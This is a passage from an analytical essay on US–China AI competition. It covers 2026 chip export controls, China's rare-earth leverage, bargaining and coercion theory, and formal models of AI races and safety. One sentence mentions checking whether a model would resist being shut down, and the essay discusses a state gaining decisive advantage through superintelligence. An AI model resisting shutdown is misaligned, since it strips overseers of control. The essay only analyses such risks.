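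Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million requested, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Business Today reports in *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* that Alibaba got permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, while Tencent got all 150,000 it asked for.

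Very few of these chips arrived. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The first significant deliveries came in August, after Beijing began issuing its own import licences. Even then, most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November, about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of its data-centre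 revenue, and then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

For this one chip, China's restrictions had more effect in 2026 than US restrictions did. The Chinese government wanted its companies to buy domestic processors, even if that left them short of compute.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau published a rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips, which took effect three days later. Anyone exporting these chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion. Data centres that already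 serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is enough to run a smaller service but far fewer than companies use to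 train frontier models.

The Institute for Progress's forecasts allow a rough estimate of the rule's possible effect. In *Chip-Exportkontrollen*, the institute expects China to have compute equal to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026 and to add 1.3 million in 2027, with about half of the addition rented abroad. Without the new rented capacity, China would finish 2027 with about 2.35 million instead of 3 million, a fifth less. If it also lost the capacity it already rents, it would have about a third less than forecast. Under the earlier assumption of fourfold growth, these losses would add two to four months to China's lag.

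The real effect could be smaller. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) points out that the Bureau will review applications case by case, so it may allow some of the business to continue. Chinese companies might also smuggle more. Still, early signs suggest that the rule is hurting. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. ABC News, cited in *Chip-Exportkontrollen*, reports that several Chinese companies are stretching the time between model releases from six months to a year or more. These are plans from the first weeks, though, and some customers may be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

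### What did Washington demand?

The controls lack the demand that coercive diplomacy requires. The stated purpose of the November rule is to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The December 2024 rules aimed to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Beijing could satisfy these aims only by staying behind. The November rule is closer to simple denial, although China's foreign ministry called it "a typical act of economic coercion", as Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports.

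Washington offered relief from its chip controls on several occasions, but there is no public record of it offering to lift one in return for a Chinese limit on AI. The conditions on H200 sales listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) protect American supply, screen buyers and raise revenue, and none concerns AI safety. Kessler defended the sales as good for the "American technology ecosystem". In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that had extended its restrictions to companies affiliated with those on its blacklist. The suspension came with a trade truce in which the United States lowered tariffs and China bought more farm products and eased its controls on rare earths.

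The reversals would also make such an offer harder to believe. Within a year Washington went from refusing H200 licences by default to granting hundreds of thousands of them, and then cut off rented compute. China's commerce ministry complained that the November rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Commerce Department issued the rule at the direction of Treasury and the National Security Council. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told reporters that different American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington made up its mind. Beijing would reasonably want to know which agency could promise that a control would stay lifted.

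### China's own chokepoint

China controls much of the world's supply of several minerals used in chips, satellites and weapons, and produces 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In April 2025, after Trump had raised tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars, drones and missiles. In October it announced a much broader set of controls. The Straits Times says China's export controls helped make Washington back down. Under the truce that followed, Beijing suspended the minerals ban and the newer rare-earth controls, and Washington gave the relief described above.

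China's rare earth controls were more successful as coercion than anything the United States has done with chips. Beijing wanted specific things, such as lower tariffs and fewer export restrictions, and it could ease the pressure once it got them. It has done so only partly, and Chinese exports of rare earths to the United States remain about 75 percent below their level before the controls, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies estimate in CNN's Japanese-language report *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*.

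The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of pressure in a 2019 article and called it weaponized interdependence. Global networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs because users benefit from choosing the supplier or bank that everyone else uses. A state with legal authority over a hub, and officials who know how to use it, can observe what flows through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The November rule involves both, since it makes data centres find out who owns their customers before it denies those customers compute.

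China and the United States can each put pressure on the other because they control different hubs. China's control of rare earths seems to work faster than American control of chips. A carmaker without rare-earth magnets may have to stop production within weeks, whereas an AI company without enough chips falls behind over many months. In a short confrontation, that speed may matter more than the American lead in AI. American control will probably last longer, because copying ASML's machines is harder than opening mines and refineries. Trump predicted in November 2026 that the United States would catch up on rare earths in ten months, but the claim met with scepticism, according to Dexter, who writes the newsletter *Trade War*. Either country weakens its hold by using it, since the other then has a reason to find another supplier.

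On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures to the new chip rule, Beijing extended its pause on the minerals ban until 27 January 2027. Zhou said China still had "many options".

### Have the controls failed?

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the controls in January 2023 because he thought they would give the United States a big lead. In an interview with The Wire China, he says they have slowed China a bit but haven't stopped it from getting powerful AI: "They're six months behind. That's it." He had just spent eight days in China, where about thirty conversations convinced him that people in the industry cared more about safety than Washington assumed. He also thinks Beijing understandably sees the controls as an act of aggression, which makes talks harder. He would not give up the controls unilaterally, but he would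 consider loosening them as a "sweetener" for an agreement to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists.

Mallaby admits that thirty conversations are weak evidence about the Chinese government. His Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party was hardly willing to do anything but accelerate. His point about criminals is stronger. A six-month lag matters in a contest between two states, but if Chinese companies then publish the weights of a dangerous model, the controls have only delayed criminals' access to it by six months.

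Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the White House and is now Mallaby's colleague, replies that the shortage will hurt China more as models need more compute, especially if American companies make distillation harder. Chhabra rightly asks where the two countries would be without the controls, but nobody can answer with much confidence. The formula above suggests that China would lag only slightly if it could buy chips freely, and Anthropic reports that executives at top Chinese AI companies blame the controls for their shortage of compute. The controls have probably had a real effect, but this evidence doesn't show how large it is.

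Critics also argue that the controls have sped up Chinese self-sufficiency. Huang has long said that shutting American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. James describes domestic chips taking over the Chinese market, and Huawei now says that its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Anthropic answers that Beijing was already investing heavily in chips before 2022, through its Made in China 2025 plan and a national investment fund, and that Chinese chipmakers remain far behind. Both accounts can be true, because the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a captive market but also withheld the machines they need to make good chips. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that China would now pursue self-sufficiency even if Washington relaxed the rules.

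This is also a problem for Mallaby's proposal. A sweetener works only if the other side wants it, and Beijing left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Nvidia's newest chips or ASML's most advanced machines would be more tempting, but the United States would give away much more of its lead by offering them.

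## How a lead could put pressure on a rival, and when pressure fails

*A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, by the political scientist Todd Sechser, quotes Schelling describing coercion as finding a bargain that the target prefers to refusal. Strength alone does not produce such a bargain. According to Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) and George's later work on coercive diplomacy, the coercing state needs a clear demand, a credible threat, a deadline or a penalty that rises with delay, an offer, and an assurance. A lead in AI helps with the threat and sometimes with the deadline, but it does not help with the demand and makes the assurance harder to believe.

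A demand that Beijing "accept limits on AI" would be too vague, because Beijing could not tell what would satisfy Washington. A ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train one model, in force from a stated date, would be clear enough. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) excludes threats without an explicit demand from its data, since they might fail only because the target misunderstood them. Even a clear demand can be too severe. Phil Haun's book *Coercion, Survival, and War* traces many American failures to demands that did not fit the threat behind them or that were too severe for the target to concede. A ceiling that bound only China would probably be too severe, because China would be giving up the means to resist Washington's later demands.

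It is less clear what Washington would threaten. It could say that American companies will keep racing if China refuses. That would be credible, but the companies are already racing, so it adds pressure only if Washington could also make them stop. Washington could threaten to withhold chips, but it already does, so any new pressure would have to come from offering to lift the export controls. Amodei's 2024 essay relied on military superiority, but a threat to use that superiority against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe unless AI has already made the state's nuclear weapons useless. By then, the lead would be close to a decisive strategic advantage.

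Schelling insisted on a deadline, but Sechser found that states rarely attach an explicit one to their threats, since leaders like to keep their options open. He treats it as an open question whether deadlines help. A growing lead could put the same pressure on Beijing as a deadline, because Beijing's position would worsen with every month it waited. A steady lead would not have this effect, since China will have lost nothing by waiting if it is still eight months behind next year. If the gap is closing, Washington has more reason to hurry than Beijing does.

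The offer also matters because of pride. Tracy notes that Schelling thought compellence could be self-defeating, because a target that expects submission to be humiliating has a motive to resist. Haun recommends giving the target's leader a way to save face and involving other great powers. Xi Jinping would lose less face by accepting an American offer he could present at home as a joint safety measure than one that looked like a surrender, even if the limits were identical.

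The more credible a coercer's threat to punish, the less credible its promise not to punish a target that complies. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *The Art of Coercion*. A target that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply. In AI, the size of this problem depends on how fast the lead is growing.

### Dividing a prize worth 100

Suppose the benefits of advanced AI, including markets and military security, are worth 100, and each side loses 10 by racing for them. If the rival has a 30 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 30 − 10 = 20 to the rival and 70 − 10 = 60 to the leader. A deal can leave both better off because it avoids the combined loss of 20. Both gain if the rival gets more than 20 but less than 40 and the leader gets the rest.

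If the rival's chance falls to 10 percent, racing is worth nothing to the rival and 80 to the leader, so the deals that suit both give the rival between 0 and 20. In general, when the rival's chance is $w$ percent and racing costs each side $c$, that range is $w-c$ to $w+c$.

| Rival's chance of winning | Cost of racing to each side | Value of racing to the rival | Value of racing to the leader | Rival's share in deals that suit both |
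|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 20 | 60 | 20 to 40 |
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 80 | 0 to 20 |
| 30% | 25 | 5 | 45 | 5 to 55 |

In this example, a larger lead moves the range of deals both sides would accept down but leaves it just as narrow, so the leader gets better terms without making agreement easier. A more dangerous race widens the range, provided both sides recognise the danger. Advocates of negotiating from a lead tend to treat getting better terms as the same thing as making a deal more likely.

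The reasoning comes from Fearon (1995), *Rationalist Explanations for War*, an article on why states fight when fighting always leaves them less to share. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and each can instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31. The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling, that each side has some true chance of winning, and that the states can divide the prize. The last assumption looks doubtful for AI, because two states cannot both dominate the world. Fearon argues that in such cases governments can usually pay each other or trade something else. The two states could also agree that neither will seek dominance.

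Fearon argues that rational states miss these deals partly because they have private information. If the leader puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent and the rival puts its own at 60, the rival will accept no less than 50 percent of what is at stake and the leader will offer no more than 40, so they cannot agree on a deal. Such a disagreement is easy to imagine in AI, since DeepSeek and the US government give very different estimates of how far China lags.

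Rival states have reason to doubt each other's claims of strength, because each side gains by exaggerating. Proving an advantage can also weaken it. Fearon describes how Japan, before its war with Russia in 1904, knew from superior intelligence that its army stood a better chance than the Russians assumed. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply told them so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. Washington has a similar problem. It could demonstrate its lead by showing Chinese officials the best unreleased American model, but Chinese engineers would learn from the demonstration, and if the model's strength lay in breaking into computer systems, China could repair the weaknesses it revealed.

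*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay that applies Fearon's article to AI, points out that satellites can show a rival's data centres but not the algorithms running in them. Spies inside the leading project would help. The essay generally favours more openness about capabilities, but adds that a state might become more aggressive after learning what its adversary has. This risk is important for this strategy, which depends on China finding out that it is losing.

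### Why a growing lead weakens the promise

The example has so far assumed that both sides keep their word. The rival with a 30 percent chance of winning expects 20 from racing. Now the leader offers it 30, but the rival gets nothing if the leader breaks the promise. If the rival thinks the leader will keep the promise with probability $q$, the offer is worth $30q$ to it. The rival accepts only if $30q$ is more than 20, so it must think the leader is more than two-thirds likely to keep the promise. If it thinks the chance is only 50 percent, it would rather race, even though both sides would prefer a deal that was kept.

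Even if the leader and its rival understand each other perfectly, they may fail to reach a deal because both know the leader's interests will change once it is stronger. No world government exists to enforce agreements, so a deal fails if one side could later profit by breaking it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

Suppose the lead keeps growing after the deal, so that the rival would have a 10 percent chance of winning a race started next year. The leader could then reopen the terms, and the deals acceptable to both sides would give the rival between 0 and 20. Even the most generous of these is no better than what the rival can get by racing today, so it has no reason to sign now. A growing lead lets the leader offer less, but it also makes the rival less likely to believe that the leader will keep to the deal.

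The leader might try to compensate the rival in advance, which Fearon's model allows. Suppose the prize yields equal yearly amounts, and each side values next year's gains at 90 percent of this year's. A prize worth 100 in total then yields 10 a year. Before its position improves, the leader can hand over at most this year's 10. From next year, racing would be worth nothing to the rival, so the leader could give it nothing. The best offer the rival can believe is therefore worth 10, while racing at once is worth 20.

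Fearon's setup leads to a general condition. Let $p_1$ be the leader's chance of winning now, $p_2$ its chance later, $\delta$ the weight on next year's gains, and $c$ the rival's cost of racing, measured in years of the prize. The rival does better to race or fight immediately if

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c(1-\delta)^2.$$

Here the left side is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.11 and the right side is 0.01, so no deal holds. A rise in the leader's chance from 70 to about 79 percent would be enough to rule out a deal. That rise is well within what advocates of the strategy hope for, since in Anthropic's preferred future the present lead roughly doubles by 2028.

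The danger is greatest while the lead is growing, because the rival can still act and can see what is coming. Once the rival's chance of winning has fallen to 10 percent, racing is worth nothing to it, and it loses little by accepting even a doubtful promise. This is roughly the situation in which Aschenbrenner expects China to give in. But this holds only if being cheated is no worse than losing the race. If the rival had shut down data centres that it needed for its defence, and a broken promise would leave it at −20, it would again accept an offer worth 10 only if it thought the promise more than two-thirds likely to be kept.

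Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of conflict that Fearon treats separately, including disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. Powell's example is Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938. The territory Hitler demanded contained much of the country's border defences, so after giving it up, Czechoslovakia could not resist when he took more. AI is at least partly the same kind of thing, because a state that agrees to stop training larger models may give up an important part of what it would need to refuse the next demand.

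As with Aschenbrenner's guarantee of non-interference, the problem is worst if the lead ends in a decisive strategic advantage. The LessWrong essay gives a more than 50 percent chance that a country would gain such an advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. This is the author's guess, but Beijing could be worried even if it thought the chance was lower.

The essay suggests two ways to make promises more believable. AI could help develop better lie detection, which might show whether leaders intend to keep a treaty. Or the leading country could train its AI to refuse to help disempower other nations. Lie detection would address only part of the problem, since a president can sincerely make a promise that a successor breaks. A model that refuses would be a stronger guarantee, but Beijing would need to know that the Americans had no second model without the restriction, which would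 require inspection.

The deal collapses because the lead keeps growing after the rival accepts. If the agreement also stopped the lead from growing, the rival's chance would stay near 30 percent and the original terms would still be worth keeping. A limit on both countries is therefore easier to believe than an American promise of generosity, although it denies the leader the larger lead it hoped for.

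### How often threats have worked

*The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), by Alexander George and William Simons, compares case studies of seven American attempts, including the success over Cuba in 1962 and the failure to persuade Iraq to leave Kuwait in 1990. Robert Art and Patrick Cronin edited another collection of American cases in 2003. According to an endorsement on the publisher's page for Haun's book, American efforts to coerce weak states work half the time, and coercive diplomacy in the narrower sense fails two-thirds of the time. An endorsement is weak evidence for these figures, but the larger datasets do not differ from them by much.

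Sechser's data are the most useful because he designed them to study only compellence. He collected 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened military force if it refused. He excluded threats made during a war and cases where the challenger had already seized what it wanted. He counted a threat as a success only if the target complied in full.

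| Type of threat | Cases | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Nuclear challenger, non-nuclear target | 33 | 18.2% |
| No nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilised or displayed its forces | 162 | 50.0% |
| No such display | 48 | 12.5% |

For comparison, Sechser cites two studies of deterrence on behalf of allies, which found success rates of about 59 and 50 percent. He tentatively concludes that compellence is harder than deterrence. Threats from democracies succeeded 40 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for threats from other governments, which counts against the idea that an elected government's threats are more credible because voters would punish a bluff.

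The table does not show that weakness helps, because states choose whom to threaten, and a weak state probably makes a demand only when it has good reason to expect success. The figures are also raw comparisons with no controls, and Sechser mentions a more sophisticated study by Beardsley and Asal, which found that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises. The very low rate for nuclear challengers also has little bearing on China, which has nuclear weapons of its own.

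Applying these results to AI requires caution for two more reasons. Only 20 of the 242 challenger-target pairs in the data consist of two major powers, and every case involves a military threat, while Washington's pressure in AI has been mostly economic. But the American record with economic and mixed pressure is no more encouraging. Sechser's *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* lists campaigns to make Iran renegotiate its nuclear deal, North Korea give up its weapons and China change its trade policies. None had succeeded when he wrote.

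A display of force makes a large difference to a threat, but an AI lead is not much like one. Moving troops costs money and signals that a government is ready to use them. Releasing a better model shows what American companies can build, but they would have released it anyway to earn money, so the release is little evidence of what Washington would do if China refused. Washington could send a costlier signal by holding back its own companies for a few months, but that would show that it could deliver a promised slowdown more than that it would carry out a threat.

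### Why strong states fail

Sechser has two explanations for the poor record of powerful challengers. One is that they demand more. In his bargaining model, the challenger makes a demand without knowing how costly the target would find a fight. It can make a modest demand safely, or seek more and risk refusal by a determined target.

In the earlier example, the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning and racing costs it 10, but it does not know whether racing costs the rival 16 or 8. A rival with the higher cost will settle for 14, and one with the lower cost wants 22. Offering 14 instead of 22 is worth the risk if the leader thinks the chance of facing the lower-cost rival is less than 31 percent. Now suppose the leader becomes stronger. Its chance of winning rises to 80 percent, its cost falls to 5, and the rival's possible costs rise to 20 and 10. The safe offer is now 10, and the risky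 offer is 0. The risk is now worth taking if the chance of facing the lower-cost rival is below 40 percent. A stronger leader gains more on average but also accepts a higher risk of refusal.

In the model, threats succeed more often against targets with a reputation for resolve, because the challenger moderates its demands in advance. If Washington believed that Beijing would rather race than accept second place, it would probably make an offer that Beijing was more likely to accept.

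Sechser's other explanation is that targets consider how their response will affect later demands. A rival that accepts 14 reveals that it is the weaker kind, and the leader will treat it accordingly in the next dispute. If it refuses, the leader may believe it is the tougher kind, and it may get 22 next time. If the next dispute counts half as much as this one, the leader has to offer 18 instead of 14 to persuade the rival to accept now. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that strong challengers tend to underestimate how much giving in would damage the target's reputation and do too little to compensate for it.

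He illustrates the argument with Finland. In the autumn of 1939 Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad against a German attack, so he demanded a naval base at Hankö, several islands and a change to the border. His negotiators tried to find the Finns' limit by pointing to islands on a map and asking whether Finland might give them up. Stalin could have accepted Finnish counteroffers, but he thought so small a country would not dare to fight, and he moved little from his original demands. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. By the end of the winter Finland had ceded more land than Stalin had first asked for, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers were dead.

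A rival's fear of further demands should be especially strong in AI, because no single agreement could settle the matter. A ceiling on training that seemed adequate in 2027 might be useless two years later, after researchers had found ways to get more out of the same compute. The leader would then have a legitimate reason to ask for more concessions, and the rival could not easily distinguish this from exploitation. Qian reported that people in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough. This makes the problem worse, because a government cannot credibly promise to stop making demands if it does not know what would satisfy it.

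### Drexler's coercive cooperation

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that a state should use pressure to push its rival towards an arrangement that benefits both, rather than to extract a concession, as in ordinary coercion. Both sides would stop seeking offensive superiority. They would use advanced AI to design and build defensive weapons on a huge scale, and to develop ways of checking that the weapons were only defensive. The arms industry would keep its work, and much of what it had built for the race would remain useful, so it might oppose the arrangement less.

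Drexler uses a table of payoffs to represent the choice between cooperating and seeking domination. If both states cooperate, each gets 95. If one achieves domination, it gets 100 and the loser gets −100. If both seek domination, each faces a gamble somewhere between those two payoffs. He thinks states choose the gamble because they do not believe that stable defence is possible. Habits built up in military institutions also push states towards the gamble, as does the fear that an adversary will exploit any move towards cooperation.

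The pressure in Drexler's scheme comes largely from the race itself. He takes from Schelling a distinction between a threat, in which a state commits itself to a punishment it might prefer not to carry out, and a warning, in which it describes what will follow from the situation anyway. A promise to answer an attack on an ally with nuclear weapons is a threat, and it may be hard to believe. Telling a rival that an uncontrolled AI race could destroy both countries is a warning. A state needs no special resolve to give this warning, and Drexler expects it to provoke less resistance and some officials on the other side to agree with it already.

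This addresses several of the difficulties described above. The demand applies to both sides, so the rival does not have to accept permanent inferiority, and the leader's own restraint provides some of the assurance. It also matches the last row of the bargaining table, where a more damaging race leaves more room for a deal. But the pressure no longer comes from the lead. Drexler accepts that either side could apply it, so China could press the United States. The pressure would be weakest on a leader that was confident of winning.

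Drexler's payoffs also favour cooperation less than he suggests. He writes that informed and rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate, but a state certain of its rival's cooperation still gets 100 by seeking domination and only 95 by cooperating. If a state caught cheating ends up in the mutual race, and that gamble is worth zero on average, cooperation is the better choice once the chance of discovery in time exceeds 5 percent. That threshold is low, but it depends on the small gap between 95 and 100, and Drexler concedes that his figures may undervalue such things as the satisfaction of crushing an enemy. If cooperation were worth 70, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 30 percent.

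The proposal depends most on the claim that AI can make defence dominant. Drexler argues in general terms that advanced AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything", and gives the example of monitoring gene synthesis everywhere to prevent engineered pandemics. It is unclear whether two hostile governments would allow such monitoring, and the example is little evidence that AI could defend against drones, missiles or cyberattacks. The AI that could design these defences also does not exist yet, and the country that builds it first may by then have the advantage that makes its promises worthless.

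Drexler adds that if a rival understood that mutual security was feasible and still refused it, the refusal would suggest hostile intent, and more military preparation would be a natural response. But he also lists ignorance of what is feasible among the main obstacles to cooperation. China might refuse out of hostility or because it doubted an untested technology, and the United States would have no reliable way to tell which. If the United States mistook doubt for hostility and sped up its own programme, it would confirm the fears that had led China to refuse.

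## Why states race and what racing does to safety

A Chinese government that rejected an American offer would probably respond first by speeding up its own AI development, which it can do without attacking anyone. In this literature, racing means accepting less safety in order to go faster, because a rival might finish first. Advocates of an American lead say it would make the race safer, since the leader would have time to be careful. Their critics reply that trying to get that far ahead makes both sides careless. Formal models support each claim under certain conditions.

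*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four beliefs behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, whoever first controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a state's security depends on who controls it first, and some other state is racing or soon will be. A state can make the last belief true by racing, because its rivals may race in response. The paper also reports a common argument for speed, that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

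### How much safety a lead can buy

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the first formal model of such a race. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team succeeds, where the enmity $e$ measures how much a team minds losing. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

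Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the rival can win only with a safety level below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth almost $s - \Delta$ to the rival, and letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The rival therefore cuts corners to overtake if

$$s - \Delta > s(1-e), \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

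To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its safety at or below $\Delta/e$. If that ratio is 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety and still stay ahead.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the limit on the leader's safety level is 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6, the rival could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4. That would be worth nearly 0.4 to the rival, compared with 0.3 from letting the leader win. If the leader chose 0.4, both options would be worth 0.2 to the rival, so it would have no reason to overtake.

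| Lead | Enmity | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 removes the danger altogether, which supports the strategy, but doubling the enmity halves the leader's safety. The same policy may raise both, and the leader becomes safer only if its lead grows by a larger factor than the enmity does. If chip controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China, but a plan like Amodei's in 2024, to isolate China until it gives up competing, would give Beijing good reason to care more about losing.

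In the model, how much safety the leader can choose depends on its lead over the nearest competitor, which may be another American company. Armstrong and his co-authors assume equal enmity between all teams, but the same reasoning works if it varies. Suppose an American rival is 0.05 behind, with an enmity of 0.25, and a Chinese rival is 0.4 behind, with an enmity of 1. The leader could choose a safety level of 0.4 if it faced only the Chinese rival, but the American one limits it to 0.2. A longer lead over China would then not increase safety unless the American companies also agreed to slow down, or Washington made them.

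The model treats precautions purely as a disadvantage to the developer. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objected that developers need some safety for their product to work in the real world. This is right, and it means that a race would not reduce safety to zero. But it gives less reason to expect developers to keep precautions that customers never notice, such as checking whether a model would resist being shut down.

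### What the rivals know about each other

The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* reports a surprising result, that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. The paper compares teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. It draws each capability at random between 0 and $\mu$. A high $\mu$ means that skill matters more than willingness to take risks. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

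| Enmity | $\mu$ | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. In the second row, however, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, which does not fit the abstract. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this later in the paper. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, whereas a team that knows everyone's takes risks when another team is close behind.

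These are averages over many possible races. For a particular leader, the effect of information depends on how far ahead it is. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader whose capability is 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.53 if it cannot see its rival's capability. If it can, it chooses a safety level equal to twice its lead, so it becomes more careful only if the lead is more than about 0.27. This complicates the advice from bargaining theory that rivals should share what they know. Proof of a large American lead might help both the negotiations and safety, but proof that the two countries were nearly level could make the terms of a deal easier to work out while making the race more dangerous.

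More competitors usually make disaster more likely. When everyone's capability is known and both $e$ and $\mu$ are 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Governments choose whether to race and how carefully to do it. Many advocates of racing treat the choice of whether to race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. Critics more often describe it as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other will. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone.

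Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the first set of payoffs below to illustrate the prisoner's dilemma, though they reject the dilemma as a description of AI. The second set comes from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024).

| One state's payoff if | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

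Let $p$ be the chance that the other state holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth $10p$ and racing is worth $2p + (1-p)$, so a state should hold back if $p$ is more than one-ninth, or about 11 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth more even if $p$ is 1, so trusting the other state gives no reason to hold back.

The 11 percent figure depends on the large payoff for mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, each state would need to see at least a 50 percent chance that the other would hold back. The two games differ in the value of racing alone. The prisoner's dilemma is the better description if a lone racer can expect to dominate the world safely, and the trust dilemma is better if it can expect a war or an AI it cannot control.

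### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing states face a trust dilemma, and they start from the premises of people who want to race. Their paper's title refers to proposals for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, such as the one the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made to Congress in 2024.

The first premise is that artificial superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that this would require a sudden jump in military power, because other states could match or interrupt a gradual one. The AI would also have to stop a nuclear-armed state from retaliating. The second premise is that states are rational, know what is at stake and care above all about their own survival.

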